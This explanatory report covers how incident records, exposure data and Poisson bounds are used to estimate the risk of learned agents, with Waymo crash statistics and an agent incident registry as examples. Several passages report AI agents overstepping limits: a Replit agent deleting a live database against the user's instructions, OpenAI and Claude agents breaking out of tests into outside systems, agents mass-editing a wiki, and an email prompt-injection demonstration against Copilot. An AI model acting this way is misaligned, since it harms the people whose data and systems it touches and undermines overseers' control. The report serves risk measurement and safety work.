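# Using Past Incidents to Estimate the Risk of Learned Decision-Making Agents, and What the Record Cannot Show About Rare Events

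## What an incident record contains and what a risk model needs from it

A learned agent chooses its actions by a rule, called its policy, that it acquired from data or trial and error rather than one a programmer wrote by hand. Driverless taxis, robots that learn to walk in a simulator and language models that run commands on a user's computer are all learned agents. An engineer who assesses a reactor can start from its design. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers of the most advanced AI systems have no such blueprint, because the inner workings of these systems are numbers that a training procedure fitted to data. Much of any estimate of an agent's risk therefore has to come from what it, or agents like it, did in the past. This evidence is the incident record, which consists of the accidents and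 close calls that somebody collected and, where anyone counted it, the trouble-free operation around them.

### Three agents and their records

Unlike its competitors, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes both its crashes and its miles. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes the large learned model behind its driving software. According to Waymo's safety page, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

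*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The humanoid had 21 degrees of freedom and was rewarded for staying on its feet. It failed if its head dropped below a set height. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one episode in 110,000. The system is old by now, but the experimenters could start it in any posture and saw every success as well as every fall, advantages that no taxi fleet's record can have.

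The language-model case is messier. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business-software community. Nobody had attacked the agent. It deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses this deletion as its running example of what can go wrong with such an agent. It defines an agent as a program in which a language model decides which software tools to call and acts on the results.

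### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An incident is a recorded event in which an agent's action caused harm, such as the Replit deletion. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, but none of these events involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). They were serious enough that Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, and the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, later examined further cases from January 2026.

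Databases differ on whether an "incident" includes near harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for events that lead to harm and uses "hazard" for those that could plausibly do so. The AI Incident Database, a public collection filled by volunteers, uses "incident" for both harm and near harm, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Counts based on these two definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

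"Hazard" is also a broader category than "near miss", since a hazard can be just a circumstance. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant leak data, but there is no documented harm to any customer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies that event as a demonstrated capability and the Replit deletion as realized harm. Of its 487 records, 336 concern a generative AI system that itself took the action, and 81 of those 336 (24%) involved realized harm. The 24% mostly reflects how many security researchers publish demonstrations, so it should not be read as the chance that an agent does damage.

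To get a chance of that sort one needs exposure: the amount of operation in which an incident could have occurred, counted in miles, hours, tasks or queries. The failure rate is then

failure rate = number of failures ÷ exposure.

US rules require companies to report their self-driving cars' crashes but not their mileage, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, took the reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 89, its then competitor Cruise 50, and Zoox 10. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell whether it was safer than Waymo or several times more dangerous. The institute could calculate a rate for Waymo's driverless operation, which had 64 of the 89 crashes over about 50 million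 miles, or 1.28 per million miles.

The unit used to count activity matters too, particularly for software agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts single tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, because the company cannot tell which of a customer's requests on its public interface belong to the same task. If an agent makes 200 calls per task, one failure per million calls is the same rate as one failure per 5,000 tasks, which sounds much worse.

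An incident record needs a separate column for severity, or how bad the harm was. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles but only 0.01 with a serious injury or death, and in 41% of its reported crashes the collision changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. A count of all crashes therefore consists largely of minor collisions. A Claude model estimated that only 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

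### From a record to a risk model

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk model is an explicit account of how harm can arise, with a probability and a severity for each path. Touzet and colleagues divide the work into scenario building, which lays out the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which puts numbers on those steps. They want to keep the two together because estimates made without scenarios tend to cover whatever is easy to measure.

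The event tree is a standard way to lay out the steps. Nuclear engineers made it prominent, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. An event tree starts with an event that challenges the system and splits at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works. In a nuclear power plant, every branch ends either in a safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission glossary, *Event tree*).

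A small tree for a coding agent might look like this (the numbers are invented). In one of every 10,000 tasks, the agent issues a command that would delete its owner's live database. A permission check stops nine in ten of these commands. When the check fails, the owner can restore the data from a backup 99 times in 100.

| Path after the delete command | Probability, given the command | Expected number per million tasks | Outcome |
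|---|---|---|---|
| Check works | 0.9 | 90 | Near miss |
| Check fails, backup works | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 9.9 | Short outage |
| Check fails, backup fails | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.1 | Permanent loss |

The bottom row amounts to one permanent loss in 10 million tasks. If an outage costs 1,000 dollars and a permanent loss costs a million, the expected cost over a million tasks is 9,900 dollars from outages and 100,000 dollars from permanent losses. Permanent losses make up about 91% of the expected cost even though they hardly ever occur. Real losses can be even more lopsided when they have a heavy tail, meaning a few extreme events make up much of the total.

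The 0.01 in such a tree is the chance that the backup fails *when the permission check has already failed*, which may be very different from the chance that it fails on an ordinary day. If the agent's credentials open the backups as well as the live data, one bad command can destroy both. With a figure of 0.5 instead, permanent loss happens once in 200,000 tasks, fifty times as often. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their quantities as independent, and they consider this assumption rarely justified. The tree also includes only the paths that somebody thought of. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a pump fails, but nobody has a comparable list for an agent that will accept any task a user types.

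### Four uses of the record

An incident record can help estimate a failure rate, build tests, train a failure predictor, and check a risk model's predictions. These uses have different requirements, so a record that serves one well can be useless for another.

Estimating a failure rate requires a measure of exposure, a fixed definition of failure, and some assurance that people reported the failures that occurred. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry cannot supply failure rates because public disclosures don't include a count of the agents in use or the tasks they ran. Where the true exposure is unknown, analysts can try a proxy. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists exposure proxies among its model's inputs, as denominators that turn raw counts into rates. Any error in the proxy carries over into the rate. Downloads of a coding agent, for example,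 would include people who never ran it.

A test can do without exposure altogether. One incident is enough, provided the report gives the circumstances and the cause. Wang and colleagues break a report into a task, an environment, a hazard within that environment, the action the agent took, and the harm that followed. In the Replit case, as they reconstruct it:

- the task was to fix a bug in a demonstration application;
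- the environment was a code repository under a freeze;
- the hazard was a suite of software tests that shared the live database;
- the action was to run those tests;
- the harm was the loss of the live data.

A news story that reports only "AI deletes company database" leaves out the hazard, so whoever builds the test has to guess it. Public databases often contain little more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that they lack logs of the agent's activity, details of the system and information about its tools, all of which investigators need to find a cause. Developers have much of this material for their own products, but outsiders cannot use it unless it is released.

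A failure predictor is a model that takes a situation and returns the probability that the agent will fail in it. To train one, researchers need enough failures and equally detailed records of successes, since the predictor has to learn what separates the two. Uesato and colleagues stored three things for each training episode: the starting condition, a description of the agent at that stage of its training, and whether it failed. Their finished humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a further 300,000 episodes would have yielded two or three falls, too few to train on. They instead trained the predictor on data from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell far more often. That works only if the early versions fell for reasons related to those that still make the final one fall. A press archive of any size would be no help in training a failure predictor, because it contains no uneventful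 episodes.

Backtesting, or checking a risk model's past predictions, requires predictions written down before the events and a record that counts the same things in the same units. The tree above predicts about 90 blocked commands and 10 restored deletions in a million tasks. If the owner's logs contain 90 blocked commands but 40 restored deletions, the owner learns, before any permanent loss, that the permission check is weaker than assumed in the model. Backtesting works only for the upper rows of the tree, however. The tree predicts 0.1 permanent losses in a million tasks, so finding none is almost no evidence that the prediction is right. Even for the upper rows, backtesting can be hard because, as Jackson and colleagues note, sources often disagree about how much damage an incident did.

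### Historical, experimental and expert data

Past incidents are only one source of numbers for a risk model. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, distinguish between historical data, experimental data and expert judgement.

Historical data are valuable because they describe events that happened in real use, with real consequences. But companies are more willing to publicise successes than failures, reports tend to give little detail, and it is often unclear how much the AI system contributed to an event and how much a person did.

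Experimental data come from benchmarks, evaluations and simulations. The humanoid's whole record is experimental. Such data are good evidence that an agent *can* do something, but much weaker evidence of how often it will do so in use, or with what consequences. The workshop's participants also worried that a model may detect that it is being evaluated, and that developers may tune their systems to the benchmark.

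Analysts fill the remaining gaps with expert judgement, which takes time and money to collect properly and is subject to the usual cognitive biases. It also depends on data, because specialists with nothing to calibrate on struggle to give informed estimates. An expert's estimate may therefore be derived from past incident reports, in which case an analyst who treats the estimate and the reports as separate evidence counts the same information twice.

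Most risk models will need all three. In the coding agent's tree, the frequency of the delete command could come from the owner's logs. Engineers could measure how often the permission check fails by sending a thousand such commands to a copy of the system. The chance that the backup fails after the check has failed might have to be estimated by people who run such systems professionally.

An experimental failure rate is easily mistaken for a historical one. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident offline and had current models work on it, and the models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions. That figure is the probability of harm *once the hazard is in place*, so it belongs on a branch of an event tree. How often coding agents wipe databases in ordinary work also depends on how many companies let their tests share a live database, which running more sessions in the rebuilt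 environment cannot show.

### Rare failures and the size of the record

The permanent loss in the tree's bottom row occurs once in 10 million tasks. If every task carries the same small risk, independently of the others, the probability that the agent gets through a million tasks without one is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

So a record of a million tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no such loss. Over a billion tasks, the expected number of such losses is 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100.

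The incident-free million also does little to distinguish this agent from safer or more dangerous ones. An agent ten times safer would produce the same record 99% of the time, and one ten times more dangerous would still produce it 37% of the time.

For language models, the gap between testing and use is larger than the gap between a million and a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. If a failure occurs once in 10 million queries, a thousand-query evaluation has one chance in 10,000 of catching it, while a service that answers a billion queries a day would average about 100 failures a day.

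Uesato and colleagues estimate that it takes at least roughly 1/ε trials to show with reasonable confidence that a failure rate is below ε, so halving the bound doubles the minimum number of trials. Their example is a car company for which a single at-fault accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least that far before it knew whether to launch. Waymo has since driven more than twice that distance, but it did so over years of carrying paying passengers, in cars whose software kept changing.

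## Collecting and coding incidents, and finding what was never reported

Waymo can count its crashes and its miles because it runs every car in its fleet. Nobody can do the same for coding agents, office assistants or warehouse robots from dozens of makers. Anyone who wants an incident record for these systems has to assemble it from news stories, security advisories, court papers and company statements, and their choices can change a headline figure severalfold.

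### Building a registry, step by step

Kumar and colleagues document these choices for their Agent Incident Registry, which covers events disclosed from 2022 up to 5 September 2026.

The team searched 17 channels, including existing incident databases, security advisories, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, academic demonstrations, and press, legal and regulatory records. They found 602 candidates. They searched in English, so incidents in non-English-speaking countries were probably less likely to be included.

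The next choice is what counts as one record. In the registry, each record covers one event, campaign, coordinated advisory or distinct vulnerability. A malware campaign with thousands of victims therefore gets one record, as does one firm's lost database. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of harm.

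Incident counts can be badly distorted when an entry may describe either a single case or a general pattern. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives an example in which a language model searched the AI Incident Database for cases where a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found two entries for 2024, which it assessed as two harms, and 12 for 2025, which it assessed as between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost the whole increase came from two entries that described a general pattern of chatbot behaviour.

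The next step is to remove duplicates, since one event can appear in a newspaper, a security advisory and a vendor's blog. Kumar and colleagues linked candidates that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, both a vendor and a date, or a similar title, and a curator reviewed every proposed link. Merging removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records. The team kept the list of merges, so anyone who disagrees with one can undo it and recount.

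Each record also needed at least one retrievable page and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event. The team preferred original sources, such as the vendor, the researcher or a court. They had one for most records and marked the 30 that rest on secondary reports as medium-confidence. They left another 52 leads out of the statistics because they could retrieve no support for them. This check proves that somebody made a claim, but not that the claim is true. Wang and colleagues had to correct some published reports when they rebuilt the incidents behind them.

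The team then coded the outcome, separating realized harm from demonstrated capability. A demonstration can still count as realized harm if it affects a real party. In one demonstration, code the researchers controlled ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to it.

A separate field records how the event came to light, which strongly predicts whether the harm was real. Harm was real in 179 of the 202 records that describe either attacks and attempts seen in the wild or failures with no attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 that came from research demonstrations or from flaws reported to the vendor.

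Coding the cause is harder. In 380 records the agent itself acted, in 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on what the system had told them, and in two a researcher had only drawn out a response. The curator flagged 113 records as debatable. To test how much these mattered, the team reassigned them all to make the share of realized harm among the records where the agent acted as low as possible, then as high as possible. The share was 33% as coded, 27% at the lowest and 42% at the highest. This check takes little work and is more informative than only noting in a footnote that some labels are uncertain.

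The last step is to mark what the sources leave out. For 390 of the 487 records, no source states whether a safeguard held or failed. Reading those blanks as "there was no safeguard" would add a finding that the sources don't support. The registry also has a field for the agent's access to tools, which is unknown in every record.

A second person checked the coding of all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues have no measure of how often two independent coders would agree. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

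### How other databases differ

The general AI databases cover a much wider range of harms than the registry but require less detail about what an agent did. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and others in US aviation, is an older model for all of them.

| Database | Where its reports come from | What one entry is | Detail on the agent's role |
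|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | A curated search of 17 channels | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Required, with "unknown" allowed |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers' submissions, which editors review | A harm or near harm, linked to reports about it | Optional |
| OECD monitor | Clusters of news articles, which language models classify | An incident or a hazard | Not required |
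| NASA's system | Voluntary reports from people in aviation | An incident, after staff merge the reports on it | Outside its subject |

At the time of the classification framework study, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor's total was about ten times larger, largely because the two collect reports differently. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions from volunteers, including 4,932 from 123 named people. Most of these contributors submit what they happen to read. The OECD monitor automatically processes articles from a news service in a rolling four-day window, so if a newspaper returns to an incident a month later, the monitor may count the new articles as a new event.

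The researchers also ran their self-harm question on the OECD monitor for US cases and got eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories by hand, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A chart of the raw matches would have shown a nearly tenfold rise based on only four cases.

Like the registry, NASA merges several reports of one occurrence into one incident. It also warns, as Kumar and colleagues note, that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. Even decades of aviation reports cannot provide a rate, because people choose whether to file them.

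### What moves the share of realized harm

Of the registry's 336 records, 81 (24%) involve realized harm. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of 20% to 29% for that share, but it treats the records as independent, and many come from the same few websites. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole websites instead of single records, the interval widened to 15% to 38%.

They also removed sources outright. Removing the largest, a single independent security-research site, raises the share of records involving realized harm to 31%, because none of its 75 records involved realized harm. Removing the ten largest sources raises the share to 40% (67 of 166), because only 14 (8%) of their 170 records involved realized harm. If security researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations next year, the share would fall to 19% even if no agent had become safer.

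The registry's figures on autonomy are even easier to misread. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems, but the last column of the table below suggests an explanation other than the danger of autonomy.

| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | With realized harm | From real attacks or attempts, or failures without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
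| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| A person approves key actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) |

The registry's records of assistants come mostly from researchers' work, which rarely harms anyone, while its records of fully autonomous systems are mostly of failures in use. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every autonomy group had the same mix of routes to publication. The recalculated shares, in the same order as the table, were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steep rise. Some of these figures rest on groups of one or two records, so they don't prove that autonomy makes no difference either. Proving that would require exposure data for each group and agents that do comparable work.

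### The filters between an event and a record

Everything so far concerns events that somebody disclosed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes the path into a public database as a series of six filters. Suppose that a coding agent at a small firm overwrites some old invoices. For the case to enter a database, it has to get through all of them:

- detection: somebody opens the folder and notices the damage;
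- attribution: they work out that the agent did it, and not a colleague or a faulty disk;
- recording: the firm writes the event down and keeps the log;
- disclosure: somebody tells the vendor, a regulator or a journalist;
- capture: the database picks up the resulting report;
- scope: the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses multiply. Take a database whose scope covers every case, so that only five filters matter, and let each pass half of the cases that reach it. The fraction that survives is

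(1/2)^5 = 1/32 ≈ 3%.

Suppose a second kind of incident is half as likely to pass each filter, perhaps because the damage is slow and the victims have no lawyer. Its chance of reaching the database is (1/4)^5 = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. If 1,024 incidents of each kind occur, the database will contain 32 of the first and one of the second. An analyst who ranks dangers by number of entries will conclude that the first kind is 32 times as common.

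Dividing the recorded count by each filter's pass rate would correct it, but small errors in the rates change the result a lot. If each of five filters passes 50% of the incidents that reach it, the true number is 32 times the recorded one, but at 60% it is about 13 times. Nobody has measured these rates for agents with anywhere near the accuracy needed to tell 50% from 60%.

The direction of the bias is easier to establish. The framework predicts that databases will catch sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related harm to English-speaking people with the means to complain, such as a fatal crash of an autonomous car that a regulator investigates. They are expected to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where no journalist covers it. Harmful chatbot conversations are also likely to be missed. The framework's researchers used OpenAI's published figures,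 and assumed that other companies' users behave similarly, to estimate that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be about a million times too high to match the three cases in the OECD monitor.

Epidemiologists have a technique, capture–recapture, for estimating how many cases every list missed. If two lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases, have m in common, and catch cases independently of each other, the total number of cases is roughly

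n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Applied to two incident databases that draw on news reports, this formula estimates how many incidents were in the news, not how many occurred. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred but only 500 were ever in the news, and each database independently caught 40% of those 500. Each then has 200 entries and they share 80, so the formula gives 200 × 200 ÷ 80 = 500. That total includes the 180 incidents in the news that both databases missed, but none of the 500 that were never in the news. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources, which would increase their overlap and lower the estimate further. Kumar and colleagues rule out using duplicates among their own registry's channels to estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

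### What AI companies found in their own logs

Developers can search logs that outsiders never see, but the disclosures of 2026 suggest that until developers search those logs, they may not know much more than outsiders do.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month before that, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The behaviour had passed the detection filter, and nobody yet treated it as the start of a serious incident.

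OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company also changed its view of the cause. It first regarded the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later attributed it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers had not wanted) to solve hard tasks. A registry that had coded the cause from the first account would now have to recode it.

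In another episode, outside researchers discovered roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. Other researchers soon traced agent activity to more websites, according to Fortune (2026). All of these traces were on public pages, and the outside researchers would have found nothing if the agents had written to private servers instead.

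On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with its first six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. By mid-October there were 19 reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most of these incidents happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest reports all concerned incidents in June, three of which OpenAI learned of only in August or September.

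Such delays make recent months look safer than they were. A count of June's incidents at the end of July would have missed at least those three. A record should therefore give separate dates for when an event happened, when somebody discovered it and when it became public, and analysts should expect counts for the latest months to rise. The Agent Incident Registry has the same problem at the end of the period it covers, because its cut-off came 11 days before OpenAI's first six reports.

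OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and had warned that this could take months.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gives the largest number, which comes from unnamed sources. It reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many arose in tests, including some in which the testers were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The cases include failed attempts as well as successful ones, and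 most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

This figure and the registry's 487 records count different things, so comparing them does not show that the public sees about one case in a hundred. A registry record is an event that somebody has investigated, merged with its duplicates and sourced, whereas the cases under investigation are steps by a model that somebody has flagged. The companies also carry out at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a small percentage of bad runs produces a very large count. The figure is good evidence that unpublished cases far outnumber published ones, but it is almost useless for estimating how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

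Anthropic reported an incident count together with its exposure, the number of runs reviewed, which is less common. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models had reached the open internet and got into outside organisations' systems. That is one run in about 23,500, or one incident in about 47,000 runs, which is another reason to fix the counting unit first. Mills cites a rate of 1.5% for attempts by a newer Claude model to escape its test environment, but Anthropic had designed those tests so that escaping was the only way to solve the task. That rate is about 350 times the per-run rate from the review, but the two measure different behaviour under different conditions, so neither can be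 used to correct the other.

Anthropic's count also rose above the initial three, so a first review gives only a minimum. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September, and *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covered further cases from testing in October.

### When a person steps in

Incident records have a different kind of gap when somebody intervenes before harm occurs, as when a test driver grabs the wheel or a user refuses a command that an agent has proposed. Nobody can know what would have happened without the intervention, since the car, for example, might have braked by itself half a second later.

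In an invented example, a user must approve every deletion a coding agent makes. Over 10,000 tasks, the user refuses 95 deletions and mistakenly approves five harmful ones, so the incident record contains five failures. If the company removes the approval step, the same tasks could produce anywhere from five harmful deletions, if all 95 refusals were needless, to 100, if all of them prevented damage. A longer incident record from the supervised agent cannot narrow that range. The five recorded failures are also a poor sample of the 100, because people tend to stop actions that look dangerous and miss those that look routine.

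Public databases usually lack even the 95. Kumar and colleagues observe that people seldom report controls that work, and only two of their 25 records on systems with human approval come from real attacks or from failures with no attacker. The number might be this low because approval works well, because few such systems are in use, or because a refused command isn't newsworthy.

An operator can keep much better records than this by logging each intervention separately, with the action the agent was about to take, the state of the system at that moment and the reason the person gave. The outcome field should read "unknown", never "no harm". Engineers can later use these entries to run the situation forward in a copy of the system without the person intervening, and replace some of the unknowns with observed outcomes.

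### What reporting laws add

Laws that require companies to report incidents mainly affect the disclosure filter. In the invented example with five filters, a law that raised disclosure from half of the cases to all of them would double the recorded share, from about 3% to about 6%. The other four filters would still remove 15 cases in 16.

The US reporting rules for automated vehicles are the most useful so far. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and relaxed some of the requirements in June 2025. Companies must report a qualifying crash whether or not they were to blame and whether or not the press covered it, and NHTSA publishes the reports. The main omissions are mileage and near misses, such as those with the school buses in Austin.

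California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced AI models. As The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that both laws are narrow. They cover only a handful of companies and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and neither requires anyone to publish the reports. The Replit deletion, which destroyed one customer's data, would probably not have to be reported under either law.

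The EU AI Act goes further. It requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report them to the EU's AI Office. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules. No one has a mandate to combine the reports or make them public. The definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that an ordinary reader would call serious.

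None of these laws can make a company report an incident it has not found. OpenAI did not know about three of its four newly reported June incidents for at least two months, so a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference during that time.

Compulsory reports also change the make-up of any database that includes them. According to Kumar and colleagues, the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of data breaches, carries a warning that legal requirements skew its sources. Industries that must report look worse than others. Reporting laws can also distort trends over time. If public counts of agent incidents jump in 2027, an analyst should first check how many of the new entries came from companies newly subject to a reporting law.

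## Estimating a failure rate from incidents and exposure

A coding agent that wrongly deleted files three times in 100,000 tasks has an observed failure rate of 3 per 100,000. Its true rate could be much higher or lower, because chance has a large effect on a count as small as three. Statisticians usually work out how much by assuming the count follows a Poisson distribution.

### The Poisson model

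Suppose an agent fails at an average rate λ per unit of exposure, and its record covers n units. The probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k ÷ k!

where λn is the expected number of failures. An agent with an expected number of three would have no failures in 5% of such records, exactly three in 22%, and six or more in 8%.

The model assumes that the rate is constant and that failures are independent, meaning one failure does not make another more likely. Even if a driverless car crashes more often on some streets than on others, its total number of crashes still follows a Poisson distribution with the average rate. But that average is an unreliable predictor of next year's crashes if the mix of streets or the software has changed.

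Independence is a bigger worry for software agents because thousands of copies run the same model, and one bad update can make many of them fail at once. Suppose a vendor finds 12 wrongful deletions in a million tasks. If the deletions were independent, the 95% interval is about 6 to 21 deletions per million tasks. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of records.) If a single bad update caused all 12, the vendor has seen only one event. The interval for one event is 0.03 to 5.6 events per million tasks, or 0.3 to 67 deletions if each event causes 12. The vendor can check for such clusters by counting failures each week. In a Poisson record with equal weekly exposure, the variance of the weekly counts is about equal to their mean, so a much larger variance is a warning sign of clustering.

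### Records without a failure

With no failures, the formula reduces to P(0) = e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of tasks, or about one in 333. Uesato and colleagues give a minimum of 1/ε trials, but that many trials without a failure give only 63% confidence that the failure rate is below ε. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three times as many.

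Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this bound to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark rate, meaning the failure rate of the comparison group, here US drivers. To show that a fleet's death rate is no worse, the fleet must drive

2.996 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

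without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death on the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. The relative error of a Poisson count is roughly 1.96 ÷ √k at 95% confidence, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

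### Waymo's serious crashes

Waymo reported driving 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. Over that distance, it reported 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.05%. These figures imply about 50 expected crashes (47 ÷ 0.9405) and about 3 observed.

The exact 95% interval for a count of three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8 expected crashes. Three or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance if the expected number were 0.6, and three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance if it were 8.8. Dividing both ends by the human figure of 50 gives 1.2% and 17.5%, a reduction of roughly 82% to 99%. This treats the 50 as known. Sampling error in the benchmark has little effect because the human record covers billions of miles, but a badly constructed benchmark would matter a great deal.

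The latest release runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles. Waymo now gives a reduction of 94.82%, or 55 crashes, which implies 3 observed crashes against 58 expected, and an interval of 85% to 99% for the reduction. The fleet apparently drove another 50.7 million miles without a further serious crash. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the fleet's earlier rate implies only 0.7 serious crashes over that distance, and about a 50% chance of none. The count may also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks each case "unknown" until the report arrives.

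Crashes that cause injuries of any severity are common enough for a much narrower estimate. The same release implies 183 such crashes against 1,024 expected, a reduction of 79% to 85%.

Splitting the serious crashes by city makes the counts even smaller. Waymo had no serious crashes in the three cities below, so it lists a 100% reduction for each. The expected number of serious crashes in each city is Waymo's mileage there times its benchmark rate for that city.

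| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected | Chance of none at the human rate | Upper 95% limit, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 37% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% | 103% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% | 194% |

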